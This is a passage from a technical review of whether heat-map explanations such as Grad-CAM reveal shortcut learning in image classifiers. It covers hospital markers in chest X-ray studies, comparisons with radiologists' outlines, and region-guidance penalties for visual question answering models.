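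An older approach is to sort the maps into groups of similar ones and have people inspect the groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) traces it to work by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019. If a few hundred wolf maps all had heat along the bottom edge, they would form their own group, and a person would need to look at only a few of them to notice the snow. This works without anyone naming the cue in advance, though a person still has to recognise it.

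*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps with segmentation, which divides a picture into labelled regions. The method records the average heat in each region in a table. For a husky classifier, the table might show that "snow" regions are hotter than "dog" regions across thousands of photographs. In the paper's tests, such tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures and barely affected accuracy. This is probably the most useful way to combine heat maps with detected regions, because it includes the background that a detector's boxes leave out.

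A check that relies on segmentation works only if the program treats the cue as a separate region. When Adebayo and colleagues ran segmentation programs on their marked pictures, the programs separated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Confirming a cue and discovering one

Confirming a visible cue that someone already suspects is easier than finding one nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps for pictures that contain the cue, and for the class associated with it. Someone who suspects that snow leads a classifier to predict "wolf" would look at the "wolf" maps of snowy photographs. If the heat falls on the snow, the next step is to remove the snow and see whether the "wolf" score drops, since even a normal network's map can mark a cue the network doesn't use.

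Discovering an unknown cue takes more luck. The user has to look at a picture that contains the cue, the map has to mark it, and the user has to realise that it has no proper connection with the task. The first condition can easily fail. If a cue appears in 2% of the pictures, the chance that 50 random pictures all lack it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 200 pictures the chance falls to about 2%, but few people will study 200 maps carefully.

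More heat maps don't help if the cue isn't visible in a particular part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the whole image slightly, so there may be no unusual region for a heat map to highlight.

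## How reliable are the checks on medical images?

Many things besides the scanner leave traces on a hospital's images. Technicians place a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, manufacturers process images differently, and patients too ill to leave the ward are X-rayed with a portable machine. Each of these traces can predict a diagnosis without being a sign of the disease. Medical images also suit a check against reference regions, because many diseases appear in a known part of the body and radiologists can outline them. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that heat maps are appealing because they could show doctors whether a model relies on the areas they would examine or on irrelevant spots.

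Researchers have sometimes based this check on very few images. Xi, Shu and Goubran (2018), in *Abnormality Detection in Mammography using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, credit classifiers with "remarkable localization capabilities" after showing one CAM for a calcification and one for a mass. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* (2022) shows Grad-CAM maps for three slices, too few to support the general claim in its captions that the model "is paying attention to relevant locations of the image".

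### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

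A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mix of new X-rays from the two, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The mixed test was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mix came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A program that ranked X-rays only by hospital would correctly order 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. It would tie on another 25%, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program, which doesn't use the image, and its AUC was 0.861.

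A network can read the hospital from the image. One that they trained for this purpose was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. This doesn't show that the pneumonia networks used the information, so they also built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and a 5% rate of pneumonia overall. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
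|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on the mixed test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but they did not improve on the Indiana X-rays. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, and it did not require a heat map. The Indiana figures are less certain than the others because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

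The study's heat maps are for the network that identified the hospital, not the ones that detected pneumonia. They use a form of CAM with a 7 by 7 grid. The published examples highlight the metal letter in the corner, but Zech and colleagues had subtracted the average from each map to bring out the strongest regions. Without that step, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Someone who saw only the published maps might wrongly think that covering the letter would remove the shortcut.

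Zech and colleagues conclude that most parts of an X-ray carry signs of its origin, such as differences in processing or compression. That is plausible, but a cell in such a deep network can depend on pixels far from its position, so some of the 36 cells may also have responded to the letter. Running the network on separate pieces of the X-ray would show whether they did.

The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Another network identified without error whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or the wards, which had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the emergency department's system stored its images with light and dark reversed.

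### COVID-19 and the source of the pictures

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied an extreme version of the same problem. Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays, mostly cut from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also made a second dataset, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

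DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on either collection did almost perfectly on new X-rays from that collection and much worse on X-rays from the other. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing. The same gap appeared with simpler networks and in a test that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. That test makes it less likely that the X-rays from the other collection were just harder to read.

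An AUC of 0.99 should perhaps have raised suspicion by itself. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from a single institution and got an AUC of 0.76, which fell to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The patients differed from those in the earlier studies, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

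DeGrave and colleagues made their heat maps with Expected Gradients, not Grad-CAM. Expected Gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many starting images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted areas that radiologists don't normally use to look for COVID-19, such as the left and right markers, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A figure with three selected maps could therefore have suggested either that the classifier attended to the right regions or that it didn't. In an Allen School (2021) article about the study, Janizek warns that a classifier may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

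The researchers then used a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually changed their labels to match, so much of what they relied on was among the features the network altered.

To test particular cues, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. They report the results as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. Converted back to probabilities, their published examples look like this:

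| Edit | Log-odds | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray, marker from a negative one | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray, marker from a positive one | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% |
| Negative X-ray, shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% |

As a control, the researchers made 1,000 changes of the same size with random patches. At most four of these had a larger effect than the real edit, so the markers and shoulders mattered. But none of the three edits pushed the probability across 50%, so the classifier must also have used other evidence. We can't tell from these examples how much of that evidence came from disease.

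A test at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well in new hospitals as in the old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it and still pass the test. Heat maps can miss shortcuts too. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) reports that Bassi and Attux found heat in areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, but saw signs of bias when they compared results on familiar and unfamiliar data.

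Some shortcuts have no location to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses a separate network to test for each kind of shortcut. If a network separates a collection's positive X-rays from its negative ones better than chance, that shortcut is present. In COVIDx, an early public collection, the positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have these shortcuts.

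Removing a suspected cue is sometimes easier than looking for it on a map. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (2025) describes blanking a 48-pixel border on test images to remove side markers. This rules out the markers as an explanation for a good result, but not cues such as sharpness, which would remain in the rest of the image.

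### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven explanation methods with radiologists on ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and medical devices such as tubes. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of the findings, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings independently. The researchers scored both the methods' maps and the second group's outlines against the reference; the second group's scores show how closely experts agree.

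Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best of the methods but worse than the radiologists. Its IoU was significantly lower for five of the ten findings and about a quarter lower on average. Its hottest point fell inside the outline less often than the radiologists' chosen point for seven findings, and 29.4% less often on average. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'.

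Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings. For one of them, consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), its IoU was 56.1% higher. This probably reflects the difficulty of agreeing on the edge of a hazy patch more than any special ability of Grad-CAM, since its hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

Saporta and colleagues gave Grad-CAM an advantage by making each map from a group of 30 networks. The best single network had a lower IoU for every finding, so a hospital that runs one network should expect worse maps. The radiologists also had an advantage, because they knew which findings were present before they drew anything. The researchers partly corrected for this by scoring only X-rays on which the networks had also recognised the finding.

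*HybridCATNet* (2026) reports a much more favourable result, with a mean IoU of 0.812 between Grad-CAM maps and the regions that radiologists marked for pneumonia. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark of Saporta and colleagues. A different network may explain part of the difference, but a score this high needs a control, such as the score of a map that ignores the X-ray.

### A map that never sees the patient

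Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) included this control in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They averaged all the reference regions in the training and validation sets and used the result as the map for every new patient. They tested eight explanation methods on two image collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and one with boxes around pneumonia.

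To score a map, they started with its highest-valued pixel and added the others in descending order. At each step they measured precision, the share of the chosen pixels that lie inside the reference region, and recall, the share of the region that the chosen pixels cover. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one scores roughly the region's share of the image, so high scores are easier to get on the larger pneumonia boxes.

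| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst explanation method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the reference regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best explanation method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, was the only method to beat the average region. Grad-CAM did about as well as the average region on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. Chest X-rays all show the same organs in roughly the same places, so a fixed area over the lungs overlaps a lot of disease. A decent overlap score may therefore show only that the map covers the place where disease usually appears.

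Arun and colleagues also scrambled the networks' weights and compared maps from separately trained networks. A method passed the scrambling test if its maps changed as much as maps of two different patients typically differ. For the other comparisons, the SSIM between the two networks' maps had to be above 0.5. "Repeatable" means that two networks of the same design gave similar maps, and "reproducible" that two different designs did:

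| Method | Beats the average region | Changes when scrambled | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | pneumonia only | pneumonia only |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes | pneumonia only |
| Guided backpropagation | no | yes | pneumonia only | no |
| XRAI | yes | no | yes | pneumonia only |
| Pixel gradients | no | pneumonia only | no | no |
| SmoothGrad | no | pneumonia only | no | no |
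| Integrated gradients | no | no | no | no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no | pneumonia only | no | no |

No method passed every test. XRAI located disease best but failed the scrambling test on both collections, possibly because its regions follow edges in the X-ray, which don't depend on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation passed the scrambling test here, although it failed the original version by Adebayo and colleagues, who used a different standard and ordinary photographs.

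The repeatability results need some care because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues compare the methods with two networks trained to outline pneumothorax, whose outputs had an SSIM of 0.976. Those outputs are probably blank over most of the X-ray, and SSIM counts two blank patches as identical, so the figure may overstate their agreement on the disease itself.

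*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) compares five training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. The overlap between the heat maps and the regions experts marked varied substantially from run to run. A hospital that retrains its classifier would therefore have to repeat the check, and a study that reports the overlap for only one trained network may be reporting an unusually high value.

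### Is the map wrong, or is the network looking elsewhere?

When a map overlaps poorly with a radiologist's outline, either the map or the network could be at fault, as with the heat outside the pituitary tumours. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Their networks recognised medical devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could easily miss a thin tube, but the networks could also have predicted that a patient had a tube from other signs of serious illness.

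One way to separate the explanations is to apply several methods to the same network and image. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (2026) does this for an X-ray with a cloudy patch low in one lung. Several methods concentrated their heat on the patch, while others put much of it on normal anatomy and the background. Because the network was the same, at least some of these maps must be misleading about it. The chest CT maps that marked the heart when the lungs mattered were also faulty. But the method that marks the disease isn't necessarily faithful to the network, and choosing it for that reason would make the check worthless.

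Knowing the type of network also helps narrow down the cause of poor overlap. On a standard DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's weights are not the cause if the map comes from the layer that feeds the final averaging step. The remaining possible causes are the coarse grid, the difference between a cell's position and the pixels it depends on, and the evidence the network uses.

Useful evidence clearly can lie outside the outline. Arun and colleagues mention that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, since doctors insert one to treat it, but much of the tube lies outside the outlined area. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier that looks for the tube could miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. The tissue around a tumour can also be useful evidence, and networks can use it to distinguish tumour types in the brain scans that Akter and colleagues used.

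Faithfulness tests can help, but they give awkward results on X-rays. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) measures how well a classifier's prediction holds up when only the parts of the image that a map ranks highest are kept. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below both a random mask (0.683) and the best method (0.735), although its maps looked more focused than the best method's. The paper advises caution about the measure because the scores disagree with how the maps look. That is a weak reason for caution, since a faithfulness test is useful because it can contradict a good-looking map. However, the random mask may have had an unfair advantage if its scattered pieces preserved the general appearance of the chest.

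A more direct test is to edit the disease out of the image. If replacing the cloudy patch with healthy-looking lung hardly changes the pneumonia score, the network is relying on something else, even if the map highlights the patch. If the score drops sharply and similar edits elsewhere have little effect, the network uses the patch, and a map that misses it is wrong.

### Boxes from a trained detector

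A network trained to find the disease does so better than an explanation method. On the pneumonia X-rays of Arun and colleagues, RetinaNet, a one-stage detector designed in part by researchers who also worked on R-CNN and its successors, scored 0.596. The best explanation method scored 0.519, and Grad-CAM scored less than 0.465. The gap was wider for pneumothorax, where a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404 and XRAI scored 0.224.

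Locating abnormalities more accurately requires much more expert work. The pneumonia classifier needed only a yes-or-no label for each of its 12,039 training X-rays, while the detector also needed boxes on the 4,870 that showed pneumonia. For pneumothorax, experts traced 1,931 outlines. Saporta and colleagues point out that such drawings are especially slow and expensive to obtain in medicine, which is much of the appeal of heat maps.

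Detectors miss disease too. *Reproducibility of abnormality detection on chest radiographs using convolutional neural network* (2020) reports that a YOLO-type detector found 71% to 97% of lesions, depending on which of five types they were. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the expert's box was above 0.5. If a hospital used this detector to supply reference regions for the type it found least often, 29% of those lesions would have no usable box.

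Arun and colleagues recommend detectors or outlining networks when the goal is to locate disease. This is sound advice for a radiologist who wants to know where to look, and who can easily verify a box by examining that area for disease. But even a perfect box around the pneumonia is no evidence that a separate classifier used the pneumonia rather than the hospital's metal letter. A heat map does come from the classifier, but on this evidence it is a rough and sometimes misleading guide.

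### What doctors do with the maps

Doctors often like heat maps. Clinicians rated the coherence of *HybridCATNet*'s Grad-CAM explanations at 4.6 out of 5. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly despite its known faults. Such ratings measure satisfaction and don't test whether the doctors could detect a shortcut.

In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) used a pathologist's ratings of explanation maps to help choose the settings of networks that classified breast cancer. This approach can expose obvious failures, but it also favours networks whose maps please the pathologist, and these may not be the networks that use the best evidence. The classification results in this study remained poor.

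Evidence on whether heat maps improve diagnosis is less encouraging than the ratings. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study of diabetic eye disease by Sayres and colleagues, in which showing doctors heat maps with the model's prediction helped no more than showing the prediction alone. That study used integrated gradients on photographs of the retina, so its result may not hold for Grad-CAM on X-rays.

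A trial on X-rays would need to compare doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who also see the map, and to report separately the cases where the classifier is wrong. A highlighted patch over the lung might help a doctor find a real pneumonia, but it might also persuade them to accept a false one. If the classifier is right nine times out of ten, a small benefit in the correct cases could hide a large harm in the others.

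## Does training a network to look at the right region correct its reasoning?

If a heat map suggests that a pneumonia classifier relies on the metal letter in the corner of an X-ray, one could retrain the classifier until the map highlights the lungs instead. Training normally rewards only correct labels, so several research groups have added a penalty that grows as the heat map departs from a reference region. The penalty often changes what the map highlights, but it is much less clear that it changes the evidence the classifier uses to choose a label. Two of the best-known successful methods turned out to work just as well when the wrong regions were used as the reference.

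### A penalty on the gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built such a penalty from pixel gradients. For each training picture, someone marks the pixels that should not matter. Let Aₙᵢ be 1 for a marked pixel i of picture n and 0 for any other pixel, xₙᵢ the pixel's value and pₙₖ the probability of class k. Training then minimises

label error + λ Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ )²,

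plus the usual small penalty on large weights. The number λ sets how much the gradient term counts. That term is zero if slight changes to the marked pixels would leave the summed log-probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the score for "wolf" is a times the strength of the wolf's features plus b times the amount of snow. In training, every wolf picture has both cues at strength 1 and every husky picture has neither. Every wolf picture then scores a + b, so a = 1 and b = 3 fits the labels exactly as well as a = 4 and b = 0. The gradient of the score with respect to snow is b, so a penalty of λb² favours the second rule, which ignores snow.

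Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients inside the right region because the gradient at an important pixel can be small when the classifier is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

Ross et al. (2017) tested a penalty on input gradients using handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square gave away the digit in training but was random in the test. Without the penalty, the network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on ordinary digits. Penalising gradients in the squares brought accuracy back to the ordinary level. This is good evidence of a real change in the network's reasoning, because accuracy is measured against the labels and not a heat map. But the researchers knew where the shortcut was, and it was well apart from the digit.

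The method assumes that the gradients describe the network faithfully, as Ross and colleagues say. But the gradient is zero wherever a score has stopped rising, as in the example of the husky's two ears. Training could therefore lower the penalty by making the score insensitive to small changes in the snow in the training pictures, while the network still relies on snow.

λ is also hard to choose because held-out images contain the same shortcut, so selecting it by accuracy on them would favour no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the label error and the gradient term are about the same size.

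Another version of the method is for users who don't know which pixels to mark. It trains one network, then trains a second with a penalty wherever the first had its largest gradients. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore ordinary accuracy. A person still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses acceptable evidence.

### Grad-CAM's gradients on R-CNN's regions

Question-answering models combine the two tools. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) introduced a model, usually called UpDn, that works on regions from Faster R-CNN instead of the cells of a feature map. It commonly uses 36 regions, each described by 2,048 numbers. The model weights each region according to the question, adds up the weighted regions and scores the possible answers.

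These models often guess the answer from the wording of the question. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that about 40% of the training questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can do well on them without the picture. The VQA-CP test exposes this by regrouping the questions so that the common answers in training are not the common ones in the test.

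To find out whether an answer depends on a region, Wu and Mooney compute a *sensitivity*. If v is the list of numbers that describes the region and P(a) is the probability of answer a, the sensitivity is

S(a, v) = Σᵢ ∂P(a)/∂vᵢ.

If a region had only three numbers, with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the sum would be 0.4. This resembles Grad-CAM but keeps negative values and doesn't multiply the gradients by the features. Wu and Mooney left out the multiplication because they wanted to count attributes that the object could have as well as those it has. Like Grad-CAM's average, the sum can hide evidence when positive and negative gradients cancel.

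HINT (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, *Taking a HINT*, 2019) trains a model so that its sensitivities rank image regions in the same order as people do. The human ranking comes from attention maps made with blurred pictures, as described earlier. If the average human attention is 0.6 inside a region's box and 0.2 outside, the region's importance is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. HINT then penalizes pairs of regions that the model ranks in the wrong order. Suppose people rank the bananas above the produce stand, but the model's sensitivity is 0.1 for the bananas and 0.3 for the stand. The pair adds the difference, 0.2, to the loss until the model is more sensitive to the bananas than to the stand, after which it adds nothing.

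SCR, Wu and Mooney's method, starts with six regions that probably matter instead of a full ranking. It penalises the model if a region outside the set affects the right answer more than any of the six does. It then takes up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the right one and reduces how much the most important region affects them. For example, if the model calls a bathroom a bedroom, SCR makes the sink count less towards "bedroom".

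Both methods act on gradients, not on the weights that UpDn gives its regions. Selvaraju and colleagues trained those weights to match human attention instead, and accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at about 39%. The effects of hiding regions one at a time had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the weights, compared with 0.48 with the gradients. A model can give the bananas a large weight and still not use them in its later layers.

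The published gains were large. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. SCR reached 49.5% with cues taken from people's written explanations and 48.5% with just the objects named in the question or answer as cues. This small difference was an early sign that careful human annotation added little.

### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both experiments and then changed the cues. In one version they reversed the human scores, so that the model learned to depend on the regions people had found least important. In two others they drew the scores at random, either once or afresh for every pass through the training data. UpDn without any penalty got 40.1% on the VQA-CP test. These are the averages over five runs with the penalties:

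| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human cues | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed cues | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random cues, drawn once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random cues, redrawn every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the versions of either method. The versions also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 90% agreement.

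They then removed the regions altogether. Their own penalty pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the right one:

loss = error(scores, right answers) + λ · error(scores, zeros).

A penalty that uses no information about the picture reached 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions. It therefore worked as well as a penalty that rewards the right regions.

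The results by question type suggest why. On yes-or-no questions, where "no" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, UpDn got 41.1%, HINT 65.2%, SCR 70.3% and SCR with random cues 74.7%. Any disturbance that makes a model answer "no" less often will raise its score on such a test. On questions answered with a number, where a model has to find and count objects, UpDn got 12.0%, HINT 13.8% and SCR 11.5%.

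Shrestha and colleagues also point to training accuracy, which fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. They argue that a model that used the right regions would not lose so much accuracy. This argument is weaker than the evidence from random cues. A shortcut raises accuracy on the training data, so a model that switched from the shortcut to the right regions could also lose accuracy there.

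The penalties improved the maps somewhat. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether, when a model answered correctly, its most sensitive region was among the three most relevant ones. This was true for 29.76% of correct answers with HINT and 19.78% with SCR, more than with the reversed or random cues. Choosing at random from the 36 regions would succeed about 8% of the time. The measure is strict, because detected boxes overlap and the fourth most relevant box may cover the same object as the first. But most correct answers still didn't pass, and the better maps brought no extra accuracy.

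### Guidance that needs the right regions

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, found a combination of penalties that fails with random cues, as a genuine effect should.

It combines four demands:

- The model should still answer correctly when only the relevant regions are visible.
- It should be unsure when only the irrelevant ones are.
- Its sensitivity to irrelevant regions should be small.
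- Its heat map should match the human cues.

The first two act on what the model does with altered inputs, and only the last two act on its explanation.

Ying and colleagues tested this with UpDn on three collections of questions, again with different common answers in training and test:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI (generated scenes) | GQA (photographs) | VQA-HAT (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
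| Labels, with regions hidden at random | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's penalty | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR's penalty, simplified | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random cues | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS beat every alternative, but with random cues it did worse than training on labels alone. This is the best evidence here that region guidance can improve accuracy on new data. The gain was smaller with LXMERT, a stronger model, whose accuracy on the generated scenes rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

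Maps that match the human cues more closely don't seem to explain the gain. On the generated scenes, the correlation between the model's map and the cues was 0.29 after ordinary training, 0.37 with the map-matching penalty alone, and 0.23 with all four demands. The model trained with all four demands was the most accurate of the three, so choosing the one with the best localisation would have meant choosing a less accurate model.

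Ying and colleagues then looked at about four million individual predictions. Where the explanation did well on faithfulness tests, accuracy rose with agreement with the human cues, from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement to about 90% at the highest. Where the explanation was unfaithful, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. The measures of right reasoning also did not help predict which models would cope with the shifted test. Accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted ones, and adding the reasoning measures gave 0.852.

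Another explanation for the weak results of HINT and SCR is that the regions were poor. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their GQA training questions had regions containing all the relevant information. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, a penalty that makes the model depend on that region can't teach it to recognise cows. Matching regions to objects by position also marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, but only 2.6 had the right content.

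Reich and Schultz replaced each region's features with a description of the object's name, attributes and position, which they could read and correct. They corrected the descriptions in training but tested on what the detector had actually found. On shifted test questions with complete information, UpDn's accuracy was:

| Penalty | Trained on detected regions | Trained on corrected regions |
|---|---|---|
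| None | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

All three penalties worked better with corrected regions, which supports the explanation. But for HINT and SCR, correcting the regions helped far more than adding the penalty did. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations are sparser and the questions less tied to named objects, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit.

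The tests may also be flawed. In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz show that a model can pass a test whose answers are distributed differently from those in its training data without using the right objects. On one such test, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but it had not relied on the relevant regions for two thirds of those correct answers.

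They therefore built a test that requires the model to use the picture. They keep a question such as "What animal is this?", change the description of the relevant region from a cat to a dog, and expect the answer to change. UpDn got only 16.3% of the altered examples right. After training on corrected regions, with no penalty on its gradients, it got 64.4%. Part of this gain may come from the similarity between the corrected descriptions in training and the altered ones in the test. Even so, clean evidence in the training data produced a large improvement that penalties had not.

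### Better maps of brain tumours

On brain scans, Akter and colleagues distinguished localisation from faithfulness. They compared their ResNet-50 tumour classifier with and without a penalty on its Grad-CAM maps. The penalty encouraged each map to move with its scan, so that flipping the scan would flip the map, and to match this flipped map better than the maps of other scans. It didn't use tumour outlines, so the experiment tests whether a penalty that improves maps also makes them more faithful, not whether outlines help.

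| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation clearly improved. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same, and the changes were no larger than the usual variation between the five groups of patients. Akter and colleagues conclude that faithfulness cannot generally be inferred from a gain in localisation. They used a single random seed, so another training run might give somewhat different numbers.

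Training may have moved the heat in the Grad-CAM map onto the tumour without much changing which parts of the scan the network relies on. More heat there means that the feature-map cells over the tumour contributed more of the positive evidence, but each cell can depend on most of the scan. A network can therefore lower a penalty on its map by carrying information from elsewhere in the scan to those cells.

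This is a particular concern with these scans. Akter and colleagues cite Wallis and Buvat (2022), who showed that a program can predict the type of tumour in this collection from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, without using the tumour. A network could therefore keep its high accuracy and learn to produce a map that highlights the tumour while still relying on the slice. Blanking out the tumour would show whether it does.

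### When accuracy improves and the map does not

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected that networks that generalize to new data would have saliency maps on the right region. They first made images with one or two crosses and a box in a bottom corner. The box's corner indicated the number of crosses in training, but the corners were swapped in the test. A network that relied on the box would therefore get every test image wrong, and the ordinary network did, with an AUC of 0.

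One remedy was to scramble every pixel outside the crosses during training, so that the network could not learn to use the box. This network did well on the test, but its heat map still highlighted the box. The map may not have been entirely wrong, since the box was new to the network and may have slightly affected its score. But anyone using the map as a check would have rejected a network that had avoided the shortcut.

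Penalties on the gradients, including the one from Ross and colleagues, kept the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and accuracy never reached its best. Another penalty worked better. It penalizes differences between the network's internal features for the whole picture and those for the same picture with scrambled surroundings.

Viviano and colleagues then used medical images in which a disease was correlated with a particular hospital or camera angle. Several of the methods improved accuracy when this correlation changed in the test images. On the simple pictures, networks with better maps had also been more accurate, but on the medical images the two were not strongly related. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. This is consistent with the finding that signs of the hospital seem to be present across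 most of an X-ray.

### Changing the picture instead of the map

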